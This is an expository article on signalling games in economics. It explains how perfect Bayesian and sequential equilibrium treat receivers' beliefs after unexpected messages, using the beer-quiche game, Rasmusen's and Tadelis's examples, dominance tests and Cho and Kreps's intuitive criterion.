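# Reasonable beliefs off the equilibrium path in signalling games

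## What should the receiver believe after a message that nobody was expected to send?

In game theory, a signalling game models an encounter between two players, one of whom knows something the other would like to know. The informed player, the sender, makes a choice that the other player, the receiver, can observe. The receiver then responds, and the response affects them both. In the best-known example, published by the economist Michael Spence in 1973, a worker knows his own ability, and an employer who sees only how much education he has decides what to pay him. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, list many more. The owner of a good used car offers a warranty, a low-risk customer accepts a large insurance deductible, a firm with low costs charges a low price to discourage rivals, and a strong deer grows extra large antlers to show that it can survive with them.

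An equilibrium of such a game is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by changing plan alone. It has to specify the receiver's response to every message the sender could send, including messages that he would never send under his plan, whatever he knows. The receiver cannot work out what such a message means from that plan, but she needs some belief about it to choose a sensible response. Economists first tried to solve this problem systematically in 1987, and *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) still calls the question of which beliefs are rational after these messages a central issue in the literature.

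### The model and its equilibrium

In the game in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng 2025), chance draws the sender's type $t$ from a set $T$, and both players know each type's prior probability $p(t)$. The sender learns $t$ and chooses a message $m$ from a set $M$. The receiver sees $m$ but not $t$, and chooses an action $a$ from a set $A$. The sender then earns $u_S(t,m,a)$ and the receiver earns $u_R(t,m,a)$. A message can be any choice the receiver can observe, whether it takes no effort or four years at a university.

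The sender's strategy gives the probability $\sigma_S(m\mid t)$ that type $t$ sends message $m$. The receiver's strategy gives the probability $\sigma_R(a\mid m)$ that she takes action $a$ after seeing $m$. Her belief $\mu(t\mid m)$ is the probability she puts on type $t$ after seeing $m$. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing about the type. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the message reveals the type. In intermediate cases, some types share a message or choose between messages at random.

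The standard solution is perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE). It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the receiver after every message, and it has three requirements:

1. Everyone plays optimally. Each type sends a message that earns it the most, given how the receiver responds, and the receiver's response to every message is best for her given her belief.
2. After a message that some type sends, the receiver's belief follows Bayes' rule.
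3. After a message that no type sends, the receiver still has a belief, and it is a reasonable one.

Textbooks number these requirements differently, so "requirement 3" is ambiguous unless the book is named. Pommey's *Game Theory*, which follows Steven Tadelis's 2013 textbook, lists four, and the third concerns beliefs off the equilibrium path, meaning after moves that the equilibrium never produces. EconPort's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* also lists four, but its third is Bayes' rule on the path, and its fourth extends the rule to off-path beliefs "where possible". Rasmusen's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2005) lists only two.

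In a signalling game "where possible" turns out to be nowhere. Bayes' rule for the receiver's belief is

$$\mu(t\mid m)=\frac{p(t)\,\sigma_S(m\mid t)}{\sum_{t'\in T}p(t')\,\sigma_S(m\mid t')}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the sender is of type $t$ and sends $m$. The denominator is the probability that anyone sends $m$. For an off-path message every $\sigma_S(m\mid t')$ is zero, so both are zero and the formula gives $0/0$. Any belief is then compatible with Bayes' rule. Keeping the prior, which economists call passive conjectures, is a substantive extra assumption, though it may look like the safe default. As Rasmusen points out, the sender's choice might carry information, and a receiver who keeps her prior assumes that it carries none.

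The word "reasonable" adds nothing to the formal definition. Sahitaj and colleagues write that the off-path belief is "unrestricted", and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3* of his MIT course on game theory, requires only that the receiver's response be a best response to some belief. For more complicated games, authors do not agree on the definition. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, complains that there is "no universally accepted notion of PBE", although economists use the term everywhere. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, finds that the whole family of solution concepts requires a player's hypothesis about past moves to be reasonable, but that each defines the word differently and leaves some leeway. This includes the stricter sequential equilibrium, which derives off-path beliefs from vanishingly rare mistakes.

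### Beer and quiche

The usual example comes from Cho and Kreps (1987), *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. The sender is a wimp with probability 0.1 and surly with probability 0.9. The receiver sees what he has for breakfast, then decides whether to challenge him to a duel. The wimp prefers quiche and the surly type prefers beer. The sender gets 1 for having his preferred breakfast and another 2 for avoiding a duel. The receiver gets 1 if she duels a wimp or does not duel a surly sender, and 0 otherwise. Each cell below gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

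| Type and breakfast | Receiver duels | Receiver spares him |
|---|---|---|
| Wimp, quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Wimp, beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Surly, quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Surly, beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the receiver believes the sender is a wimp with probability $\mu$, her expected payoff is $\mu$ from a duel and $1-\mu$ from sparing him. She is willing to duel only if $\mu$ is at least 1/2.

The types cannot separate in equilibrium. If each has the breakfast he prefers, the receiver duels anyone who eats quiche and spares anyone who drinks beer. The wimp then gets 1 from quiche and could get 2 from beer, so he switches. If instead the wimp drinks beer and the surly type eats quiche, beer brings a duel and the wimp gets 0, but he could get 3 by eating quiche. Letting the types randomise does not produce an equilibrium either, so only pooling remains.

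When both types drink beer in equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing from seeing it. Her belief that the sender is a wimp stays at 0.1, so she doesn't duel. The surly type gets 3, his highest possible payoff, so only the wimp, who gets 2, could gain by switching to quiche. If the receiver duels after quiche with probability $d$, the wimp gets $3-2d$ from eating it, so he stays with beer only if $d$ is at least 1/2. The receiver must therefore be willing to duel after quiche, which requires her to believe that a quiche-eater is a wimp with probability at least 1/2.

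Both types can also pool on quiche. The receiver again keeps her belief at 0.1 and does not duel, so the wimp gets 3 and the surly type gets 2. The surly type would get $3-2d$ from beer, where $d$ is now the probability of a duel after beer, and he stays with quiche only if $d$ is at least 1/2. The receiver must therefore believe that a beer-drinker is a wimp with probability at least 1/2.

Both profiles are perfect Bayesian equilibria, and the same threshold supports each. The belief behind the quiche equilibrium still looks odd. A wimp in that equilibrium already has his favourite breakfast and no duel, for a payoff of 3. Beer could bring him 2 at best. The surly type has 2 and could rise to 3. Of the two, then, the receiver has to suspect the one who would lose by drinking beer however she responded, and she has to suspect him heavily, because wimps are rare to begin with. Suppose wimps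 drink beer by accident with some small probability $\varepsilon_w$ and surly types with probability $\varepsilon_s$. Bayes' rule works again, and it gives

$$\mu(\text{wimp}\mid\text{beer})=\frac{0.1\,\varepsilon_w}{0.1\,\varepsilon_w+0.9\,\varepsilon_s}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\quad\text{only if}\quad \varepsilon_w\ge 9\,\varepsilon_s.$$

Wimps would have to choose beer at least nine times as often as people who like beer. Rasmusen raises the same objection to an equilibrium in a different game, in which a firm keeps rivals out of its market because it believes that any rival that enters is weak with probability 0.9, although weak and strong rivals are equally common. He finds no justification for assuming that weak rivals would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones.

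The corresponding belief in the beer equilibrium is easy to accept because the off-path breakfast is quiche, which the wimp likes, and only he could gain by eating it.

Most readers conclude that beer is the sensible equilibrium and that quiche is an artefact of a definition that lets the receiver believe anything. It is difficult to state a rule that selects beer here without giving bad results in other games. Passive conjectures, the most neutral-sounding rule, fail even in this game. If the receiver keeps her prior of 0.1 after any surprise, she spares the beer-drinker, which eliminates the quiche equilibrium. But she also spares the quiche-eater, so the wimp switches to quiche and the beer equilibrium is eliminated too. The game has no other equilibrium outcomes, so passive conjectures leave it without an equilibrium.

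### How beliefs about unsent messages shape what people do

Pommey explains that the receiver's belief after a message nobody sends matters because the sender's choice depends on it. To check that his plan is optimal, the sender has to know what each alternative would bring him. That depends on how the receiver would respond, which in turn depends on what she would believe. If her belief is unspecified, nobody can say whether his plan is optimal. In the quiche equilibrium, nine in ten senders eat a breakfast they dislike because of what the receiver would infer from a message she never receives.

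Pommey uses an employment game from Tadelis in which a quarter of workers have high ability. A graduate degree costs a high-ability worker 2 and a low-ability worker 5, and neither learns anything from it. The employer can assign a worker to a skilled job that pays 10 or a less skilled one that pays 6. A high-ability worker earns the employer 10 in the skilled job and 5 in the less skilled one, while a low-ability worker earns the employer 0 and 3 respectively.

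In one equilibrium, high-ability workers take the degree and get the skilled job, for a net payoff of 8, while the others skip it and get 6. In another, nobody takes the degree and everyone gets 6. The second equilibrium depends on what the employer would believe about a graduate. If she thinks a graduate has high ability with probability $\mu$, the skilled job is worth $10\mu$ to her and the other job $5\mu+3(1-\mu)$, so she offers the skilled job once $\mu$ reaches 3/8. Every high-ability worker would then get the degree if $\mu$ were above 3/8. The second equilibrium therefore requires a belief of at most 3/8, even though nobody graduates in it. Passive conjectures, which keep the belief at the prior of 1/4, support this pooling equilibrium but would rule out the corresponding one in the breakfast game.

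Kreps and Sobel note that in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither player gain by changing strategy alone, the receiver can deter a message by threatening to blow up the world. No sender sends the message, so she never has to carry out the threat and loses nothing by making it. PBE rules out such threats because it requires the receiver to respond optimally to some belief, and no belief makes blowing up the world a best response. It still allows a receiver who, in their phrase, "threatens with beliefs" by attributing any unexpected message to the worst type and responding as she would to that type. In many applications, this deters every sender from sending the message.

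Cho and Kreps attribute the large number of equilibria typical of these games to the "wealth of beliefs" open to the receiver after unexpected messages. In Spence's model of education, Wolitzky finds a continuum of separating equilibria and another of pooling equilibria. The model therefore permits nearly any level of schooling and predicts very little about it. The same problem arises in trade when a price offer can reveal what the proposer knows about the asset. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) observes that what the receiver would infer from prices nobody offers affects which prices the proposer does offer.

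Experience within the equilibrium cannot correct a bad off-path belief either, since the message that would test it is never sent. Economists often defend an equilibrium as a self-enforcing convention, because each player sees the others keep to it and does best by keeping to it too. Milchtaich argues that a belief about a situation that never arises has no such support, and that the analyst in effect picks it, as one picks a strategy, but without having to show that it is optimal for anyone.

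### What explains the deviation?

Rasmusen has an example in which different stories about the sender lead to different beliefs. Ninety percent of students hate economics and ten percent love it. A student who applies to a PhD programme and is rejected gets a payoff of −1. Admission gives the student and the university 20 each if the student loves economics and −10 each if the student hates it. Consider the equilibrium in which nobody applies because the university would reject anyone who did. If a student applies anyway, the university should admit them if the probability that they hate economics is below 2/3, so its decision depends on why it thinks they applied.

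The university might treat an unexpected application as a slip, which lovers and haters of economics are equally likely to make. The probability of a hater is then still 0.9, so the university rejects the applicant and the equilibrium holds. It might instead assume that the student hoped to gain by applying. A hater loses whether or not he is admitted, so the applicant must be a lover, the university admits him, and the equilibrium fails. Or, as Rasmusen suggests, the university might reason that anyone foolish enough to apply when rejection is certain cannot have the good taste to love economics. The probability of a hater is then 1, and the equilibrium holds. All three beliefs satisfy the formal definition of PBE. David Kreps, co-author of the quiche example, conceded in a 2023 textbook passage, which Zeng quotes, that what counts as intuitive here "is largely subjective".

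The proposals for restricting off-path beliefs differ mainly in how they explain the deviation. It may be a mistake, in which case the receiver has to ask which types are more likely to make it. It may be an attempt to gain, in which case she should consider the types that could benefit. The intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps starts from this idea and excludes types that could only lose. The deviation may also be a claim about the sender's type, which the receiver should believe if making it would benefit exactly the types it describes. The sender may be trying to move play to another equilibrium that he prefers, in which the message is ordinary and already has a meaning. Or he may be experimenting to find out how receivers respond, in which case receivers will have seen the message before and can learn from experience who tends to send it.

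## Does sequential equilibrium already restrict these beliefs?

Supposing that people occasionally make mistakes is one way to obtain a belief where Bayes' rule gives none. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) builds a solution concept on this idea for games with any number of players and moves. The concept rules out some strange beliefs in games with several receivers or later stages, but none in an ordinary signalling game, so the quiche and beer equilibria are both sequential equilibria.

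### Beliefs as the limit of mistakes

If every type sent every message with at least some small probability, Bayes' rule would always work. Game theorists call a strategy that gives every available choice a positive probability fully mixed. Kreps and Wilson call strategies and beliefs consistent if some sequence of fully mixed strategies converges to the equilibrium strategies, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives along the sequence converge to the equilibrium beliefs. For the receiver in a signalling game this means

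$$\mu(t\mid m)=\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{p(t)\,\sigma_S^k(m\mid t)}{\sum_{t'\in T}p(t')\,\sigma_S^k(m\mid t')},$$

where $\sigma_S^k$ is the sender's $k$-th fully mixed strategy. A sequential equilibrium is consistent, and every choice in it is optimal given the beliefs. The analyst may pick the sequence. As Rasmusen notes, the equilibrium has to be the limit of some such sequence, though not of every one, and robustness to all small mistakes is a much stronger demand.

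The idea of small mistakes, or trembles, comes from Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of 1975. Selten required each player's strategy to be a best reply to the others' strategies, mistakes included, at every point in the sequence. Kreps and Wilson use the mistakes only to derive beliefs, and require optimal play in the limit, where the mistakes have disappeared. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, illustrates the difference with a game in which two players choose at the same time. Each gets 1 if the first plays U and the second plays L, and 0 otherwise. If they play D and R, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a sequential equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the second player plays L by mistake, the first does better with U, so the equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect. The difference between the two concepts depends on exact ties like this one.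 Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, and Kreps and Wilson showed that, for all but exceptional payoffs, almost every sequential equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

### Why a signalling game lets every belief through

Take any PBE of a signalling game with finitely many types, messages and actions, where every type has positive prior probability. Let $m$ be an off-path message and $\mu(t)$ the belief that the equilibrium assigns after it, however odd. For a small $\varepsilon>0$, let each type $t$ send $m$ by mistake with probability

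$$\sigma_S^\varepsilon(m\mid t)=\frac{\varepsilon\,(\mu(t)+\varepsilon)}{p(t)}.$$

If there are $n$ types, Bayes' rule now gives

$$\mu^\varepsilon(t\mid m)=\frac{\varepsilon(\mu(t)+\varepsilon)}{\sum_{t'}\varepsilon(\mu(t')+\varepsilon)}=\frac{\mu(t)+\varepsilon}{1+n\varepsilon}\;\longrightarrow\;\mu(t)\quad\text{as }\varepsilon\to0.$$

The $\varepsilon$ outside the bracket makes the mistakes vanish in the limit, while the one inside keeps their probability positive even for a type that the receiver rules out entirely. Dividing by $p(t)$ cancels the prior, so a rare type has to make mistakes more often.

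To finish the proof, we do the same for every other off-path message. We also have each type send the on-path messages it normally avoids with probability $\varepsilon$, and scale down its equilibrium choices so that the probabilities add up to one. Every on-path message still has positive probability in the limit, so beliefs after it converge to those Bayes' rule gives in the PBE. The receiver can make small mistakes too, but she moves last, so they affect nobody's beliefs. The PBE is therefore consistent, and its choices were already optimal, so it is a sequential equilibrium.

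In the quiche equilibrium, the receiver has to believe that a beer-drinker is a wimp with probability at least 1/2. Suppose she believes this with probability 0.6. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the construction has wimps drink beer by mistake 6.1% of the time and surly types about 0.46% of the time, and Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.598. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the rates fall to about 0.60% and 0.045%, and the belief is 0.5998. In both cases wimps make the mistake about 13 times as often as surly types, and the definition doesn't require a reason for this difference. Manea points out that any belief of at least 1/2 will support either pooling outcome, so the game has infinitely many sequential equilibria but only two outcomes.

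Selten's stricter test does not rule out the quiche equilibrium either. With a belief of 0.6, the receiver strictly prefers to duel a beer-drinker, and both types strictly prefer quiche to beer followed by a duel. Small enough mistakes cannot reverse these preferences, so the equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

In Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, which Manea also covers, a player must be far less likely to make a mistake with a larger expected loss than one with a smaller expected loss. This requirement supports the equilibrium in which both types choose quiche. Suppose the sender plans his breakfast before he learns his type, and beer will lead to a duel. A plan that switches only the wimp to beer loses 3 with probability 0.1, an expected loss of 0.3. A plan that switches only the surly type loses 1 with probability 0.9, an expected loss of 0.9. The wimp's mistake must therefore be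 far more likely, so the receiver should be nearly certain that a beer-drinker is a wimp. If each type counts as a separate player, Myerson's rule does not compare their mistakes, and the receiver can again hold any belief about a beer-drinker.

*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) proves a more general equivalence. It considers finite games in which players have independent types and observe each other's past actions, and sets conditions on how beliefs about each player's type may change. The resulting PBE coincides with sequential equilibrium if the game has only two periods, or if each player has at most two possible types. A signalling game has two periods, so the equivalence holds however many types the sender has.

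Teachers nevertheless disagree about whether to use sequential equilibrium or PBE. A course text from MIT OpenCourseWare recommends sequential equilibrium because it is better defined, though the two are equivalent in the games the text covers. Manea also prefers it, because different authors define PBE differently. Rasmusen drops the limit condition because he thinks it adds more difficulty than usefulness. The choice makes no difference in a finite signalling game, but the original definition of sequential equilibrium does not apply to models with a continuum of messages, such as Spence's when schooling can take any value.

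### Where consistency does restrict beliefs

The proof works because the sender knows his type and there is only one receiver. The first condition lets each type have its own rate of mistakes, and the second means that no other belief has to fit the same rates. Some games don't meet both conditions.

If two receivers see the same off-path message and have no other information, consistency forces them to hold the same belief, because both apply Bayes' rule to the same mistakes. One employer cannot take an unexpected graduate for a high-ability worker while another takes her for a low-ability one. A similar restriction applies to a single receiver with private information of her own, as in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, where the receiver of a price offer also has a signal about the asset. The model derives her beliefs about an unexpected price from one sequence of perturbed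 probabilities, whichever signal she has. If she sees signal $r$ with probability $q(r\mid t)$ when the type is $t$, and the sender does not see it, then as long as she rules out neither of two types,

$$\frac{\mu(t\mid m,r)}{\mu(t'\mid m,r)}=\left[\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{p(t)\,\sigma_S^k(m\mid t)}{p(t')\,\sigma_S^k(m\mid t')}\right]\frac{q(r\mid t)}{q(r\mid t')}.$$

The analyst can choose the bracket freely, but it is the same for every signal.

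Suppose the receiver in the breakfast game also shakes the sender's hand after he has eaten. A surly sender's grip is firm with probability 0.8 and a wimp's with probability 0.2. To deter surly types from drinking beer, the receiver must be willing to duel even some beer-drinkers with a firm grip, so she must believe that such a person is a wimp with probability at least 1/2. Consistency then requires her to put the probability at 16/17 or more if his grip is weak. Wimps now have to drink beer by mistake at least 36 times as often as surly types, compared with nine times without the handshake. Consistency still allows this, so the quiche equilibrium survives.

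The second kind of restriction is that mistakes by different people must be treated as independent. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) describes three firms that decide whether to invest. A firm earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2 if it invests and nothing otherwise. Firms A and B choose simultaneously, and C sees B's choice but not A's. In equilibrium all three invest. Suppose C sees that B has not invested. C will invest only if it thinks the probability that A invested is at least 1/2. In a sequential equilibrium C must remain certain that A invested, because B's mistake is no evidence about A. Merotto and Wolitzky find this too strict, because C might reasonably suspect that some shock the model leaves out has hit both firms.

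Consistency also prevents a player's deviation from revealing something he does not know. Game theorists call this condition "no signalling what you don't know". Manea explains that a player who cannot tell two situations apart is equally likely to make a mistake in either, so the mistake is no evidence about which one he was in. Lecture notes from NYU give an example in which chance picks one of two equally likely states and the first player moves without seeing which. The weakest definition of PBE allows the second player to believe anything about the state after a move she did not expect, but if she attributes the move to a mistake, she has to keep her belief at 1/2.

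The condition can change the outcome as well as the beliefs. Watson (2025) gives an example in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* where the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and neither player observes it. Player 1 publicly chooses an experiment that gives player 2 information about the state. Player 2 then picks action 0, which has a payoff of 0 for her, or action 1, which has a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 always wants her to pick action 1. His best experiment recommends action 1 whenever the state is 1, and half the time when it is 0. After that recommendation, player 2 believes the state is 1 with probability 2/3, which makes her just willing to follow it. She therefore takes action 1 three quarters of the time.

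Under the weakest definition of PBE, player 1 can instead choose an experiment in equilibrium that reveals the state, and he then gets action 1 only half the time. If he switches to the better experiment and it recommends action 1, player 2 concludes that the state is certainly 0. She treats his choice of experiment as evidence about the state, even though he has never observed it. Sequential equilibrium excludes this belief, and when player 1 has a finite set of experiments, it predicts that he chooses one close to his best.

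This restriction doesn't rule out any beliefs in the breakfast game because the sender knows whether he is a wimp. The receiver could take his choice of beer as evidence of either type.

### Does everyone need the same theory of a surprise?

Manea raises the objection that players have no obvious reason to explain a deviation by the same trembles when nobody expected it. He replies that equilibrium analysis already assumes that players agree about one another's strategies, and consistency extends this agreement to deviations. His reply shows how the assumption fits with the rest of equilibrium analysis, but it does not explain how players come to agree about deviations they never see.

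The objection concerns two separate assumptions, that players share a theory and that mistakes are independent under that theory. Merotto and Wolitzky drop only the second in their main definition, where players have common beliefs but may think that past mistakes were correlated, as in the investment example. They also define a version in which each player has his own theory. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) likewise keeps a common theory. It starts from correlated equilibrium, in which players follow private recommendations that may be correlated, and derives all off-path beliefs from one slightly perturbed distribution of recommendations.

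In *The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity*, Battigalli and Catonini (2022) show that their assumptions about how players in a signalling game reason lead only to a PBE with heterogeneous off-path beliefs. Different receivers may infer different things about the sender's type from the same off-path message. Shared beliefs therefore require an extra assumption.

Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, recounts that Kreps and Wilson thought their limit-of-mistakes definition "not completely intuitive" and tried to justify it by structural consistency, the condition that a surprised player can always explain what has happened by some single alternative set of strategies. Kreps and Garey Ramey later found a game in which every sequential equilibrium violates this condition. The definition is still precise, but structural consistency does not justify it.

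### Definitions without mistakes

Constructing sequences of mistakes is also laborious, and several authors have tried to get the useful restrictions more directly. Watson's version is called plain consistency. Suppose a player initially thinks that two parts of the other players' behaviour are independent, and then learns one fact about each part. She should update her beliefs about the two parts separately. If one fact is a complete surprise, Bayes' rule gives her no belief about that part, but she must still use the rule for the other. In symbols, if she learns that one part lies in $E_L$ and the other in $E_{-L}$, her new belief about the first must be

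$$p'_L(X_L)=p_L(X_L\mid E_L)\quad\text{whenever}\quad p_L(E_L)>0,$$

even if $p_{-L}(E_{-L})=0$. In one of Watson's examples, one player's surprising move comes with the news that another player has chosen $d$ or $e$, whose initial probabilities were 0.2 and 0.6. Plain consistency fixes the new probabilities at 1/4 and 3/4, while several other definitions of PBE leave them open.

Plain consistency applies to infinite games and does not generally require different players to explain a surprise in the same way. Watson also offers it as a remedy for loose use of PBE. He examined ten articles from 2022 and 2023 in the five leading general economics journals, all about games in which one player sends or arranges information for others. One article did not formally define the PBE it used, and seven did not analyse the full game.

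Watson proves that in such games plain consistency requires a surprised player to assume that the sender deviated and that chance moves still followed their given probabilities. She forms a belief about which strategy the sender was using, then applies Bayes' rule to the state given that strategy. This rules out the strange belief about the experiment, but it does not further restrict beliefs in an ordinary signalling game. For any distribution $\mu$ over types, the receiver can put probability $\mu(t)$ on the strategy in which only type $t$ sends the unexpected message, and her belief about the type is then $\mu$.

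Bonanno replaces mistakes with a ranking of histories (sequences of moves) by plausibility. He takes the idea from the theory of belief revision that the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed to describe how a person should change her beliefs when she learns that one of them is false. Adding a move to a history can never make it more plausible. At every point, at least one move leaves plausibility unchanged, and if a player cannot tell two histories apart, the same moves must leave it unchanged after both. Chance moves never change it.

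Strategies and beliefs fit the ranking if players give positive probability to exactly those moves that leave a history as plausible as it was, and a surprised player gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories that agree with what she has seen. For a PBE, Bonanno also requires that choices be optimal throughout the game and that beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, including after a surprise.

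In the quiche equilibrium, "wimp eats quiche" and "surly eats quiche" share the top rank. "Wimp drinks beer" and "surly drinks beer" must both rank lower, but the definition does not fix their order. If "wimp drinks beer" is the more plausible of the two, the receiver is certain that a beer-drinker is a wimp. If they tie, she can give the wimp any positive probability below one. Merotto and Wolitzky use a similar device for their own concept, giving each position in the game a rank and a probability relative to others of that rank. This device makes their definition easy to check, but the definition also allows the belief behind the quiche equilibrium.

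Milchtaich observes that beliefs in sequential equilibrium reflect only the structure of the game tree and not the payoffs, and these approaches share that feature. The tree shows who knows what and the order in which people move, but it does not show preferences, such as wimps' dislike of beer.

### Rules of thumb

Modellers who wanted a definite answer often adopted a simple convention, most commonly passive conjectures, which keep the prior after an unexpected message. Rasmusen describes the supporting argument that the deviation is a mistake and all types are equally likely to make it. Kreps and Wilson's definition allows any pattern of mistakes, so this argument amounts to choosing a sequence in which every type sends $m$ by mistake with the same probability $\varepsilon$. That probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves the prior.

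The rule that players keep their prior beliefs after an unexpected move works well in Rasmusen's entry game, in which weak and strong rivals are equally common. The incumbent gets 50 from accommodating a rival that enters, 60 from fighting a weak one and 0 from fighting a strong one. Under its prior, it expects only 30 from fighting, so it accommodates, and the equilibrium in which no rival enters fails. In the breakfast game, the same rule eliminates both equilibria, as the previous section showed.

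A modeller can instead have the receiver assume the worst about anyone who surprises her. She is then certain that anyone who has the unexpected breakfast is a wimp, so she duels him, and both equilibria survive. Alternatively, the modeller can require what Rasmusen calls complete robustness, under which the receiver's response must be best whatever she believes after the surprise. This works when beliefs hardly matter, for example if the incumbent would lose by fighting any rival. In the breakfast game, however, no response qualifies, because the receiver should duel a wimp but not a surly sender.

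| Rule for the unexpected breakfast | Belief that the sender is a wimp | Beer equilibrium | Quiche equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | any belief, if her response is best for it | survives | survives |
| Keep the prior | 0.1 | fails | fails |
| Assume the worst | 1 | survives | survives |
| Be robust to every belief | all from 0 to 1 | fails | fails |

None of these rules distinguishes between the two equilibria. The receiver's payoff depends on whether the sender is a wimp but not on what he eats, so the same beliefs would lead her to duel after either breakfast. A rule that treats an unexpected beer the same way as an unexpected quiche will therefore keep both equilibria or reject both.

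Rasmusen also suggests avoiding the problem by changing the model so that each message has at least a few senders who always choose it. In his admissions game, one could add a few students who love economics and also enjoy writing applications. An application would then never be a surprise, and the university would know that it came from someone it wanted. In the breakfast game, adding a few surly senders who drink beer whatever the consequences would destroy the quiche equilibrium, while adding wimps who do the same would preserve it. The modeller still has to decide which type is more likely to drink beer when others choose quiche, but does so by choosing which of these senders to add.

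Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium has much in common with complete robustness. It requires play to be optimal under every belief that Kreps and Wilson's consistency allows. In a signalling game, consistency allows any belief off the equilibrium path, so the breakfast game has no agnostic sequential equilibrium. He suggests first discarding beliefs that conflict with the sender's interests, then testing robustness against the rest. This makes the test easier to pass, and he shows that in the breakfast game it can make his concept coincide with sequential equilibrium. To decide which beliefs to discard, the receiver has to ask what each type could gain from the message.

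## Can types that could only lose be ruled out?

A receiver who sees an unexpected message can start by ruling out the types that could only lose by sending it. She can compare the message with the sender's other options, which doesn't depend on the equilibrium the players are in, or with what he would have earned by sticking to the equilibrium. Only the second comparison eliminates the quiche equilibrium, but it requires a stronger assumption about what the sender expects.

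### Two kinds of dominance

Let $BR(m,S)$ be the set of responses to message $m$ that are best for the receiver under some belief that puts all its probability on types in $S$. $BR(m,T)$ then contains every response she could justify at all. A message $m$ is dominated for type $t$ if some other message $m'$ is sure to pay that type more:

$$\max_{a\in BR(m,T)}u_S(t,m,a)\;<\;\min_{a\in BR(m',T)}u_S(t,m',a).$$

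A message $m$ is dominated for a type if even the most favourable response to $m$ leaves that type worse off than the least favourable response to another message $m'$. Streb (2018), in *Credible signals*, uses the term "dominance requirement" for the rule that the receiver put no probability on a type for which the message is dominated. Streb thinks the rule makes perfect sense, because rational players do not choose strictly dominated strategies.

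In the breakfast game this requirement has no effect. A wimp who expects the receiver to duel quiche-eaters and spare beer-drinkers should drink beer, which gives him 2 instead of 1. By the same reasoning, a surly sender who expects the opposite should eat quiche. Neither breakfast is dominated for either type, so both equilibria survive.

The other comparison uses $u^*(t)$, the payoff that type $t$ earns in the equilibrium under examination. A message is equilibrium-dominated for type $t$ if

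$$\max_{a\in BR(m,T)}u_S(t,m,a)\;<\;u^*(t).$$

In the quiche equilibrium $u^*(\text{wimp})=3$, and beer gives the wimp at most 2, so beer is equilibrium-dominated for him. This test excludes every type that plain dominance excludes. If $m'$ always gives a type more than $m$ could, that type can send $m'$, so its equilibrium payoff must be higher than anything $m$ could give. The converse fails because beer is equilibrium-dominated for the wimp but not plainly dominated.

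To apply plain dominance, the receiver only has to think that the sender is rational and expects a response she could justify. To apply equilibrium dominance, she must also think that he was counting on his equilibrium payoff $u^*(t)$ if he didn't deviate, although he has just done something that no type does in that equilibrium. The wimp's payoff of 3 depends on her sparing people who eat quiche, and she spares them because most of them are surly. Joseph Stiglitz objected that once some types deviate, the others may not be able to count on their equilibrium payoffs.

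Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, make the assumption explicit by constructing a second game. In it, the sender can either take $u^*(t)$ for certain or send a message that nobody sends in the original equilibrium, to which the receiver responds as before. A message that is equilibrium-dominated in the original game is dominated in the new one. The wimp, for example, chooses between a certain payoff of 3 and a beer that brings him 0 or 2. Sobel and colleagues admit that they have no formal justification for fixing the payoffs on the equilibrium path while leaving the responses off it open. They suggest, as an informal justification, that players who learn from experience may find out what the usual messages bring before they know much about the others.

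### The intuitive criterion

Kreps and Sobel trace the use of equilibrium dominance to an informal argument by Sanford Grossman in 1981. Cho and Kreps turned it into a formal test, which they called the intuitive criterion. Take a PBE and an off-path message $m$. The test has two steps:

1. Find the types that would at least break even if the receiver responded in the way that suited them best:

$$D(m)=\Big\{t\in T:\ \max_{a\in BR(m,T)}u_S(t,m,a)\ \ge\ u^*(t)\Big\}.$$

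2. Assume that the receiver believes the sender is one of these types. The equilibrium fails if some type $t$ in $D(m)$ then gains whatever she does:

$$\min_{a\in BR(m,D(m))}u_S(t,m,a)\;>\;u^*(t).$$

An equilibrium satisfies the criterion if it fails at no off-path message. As Zeng points out, the first step considers the best case for the sender, so the receiver excludes a type only if no response could make the deviation worthwhile for it. The second step considers the worst case, so a type upsets the equilibrium only if it is sure to gain. For this reason, Ray (2006), in *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium*, considers the criterion fairly conservative if one accepts that deviations may be deliberate.

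In the quiche equilibrium, beer is the message to test. The receiver could justify either a duel or no duel after seeing beer, depending on her belief. The wimp gets at most 2 from drinking beer, compared with 3 in equilibrium, so the first step excludes him. The surly type can get 3, compared with 2 in equilibrium, so he stays in. In the second step, the receiver is certain that a beer-drinker is surly, and her only best response is not to duel. The equilibrium therefore fails, because the surly type gains by switching to beer.

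In the beer equilibrium, only the wimp could gain by switching to quiche, so the receiver must be certain that a quiche-eater is a wimp, and she duels him. The wimp would then get 1 by switching, so he keeps drinking beer and the equilibrium survives the test.

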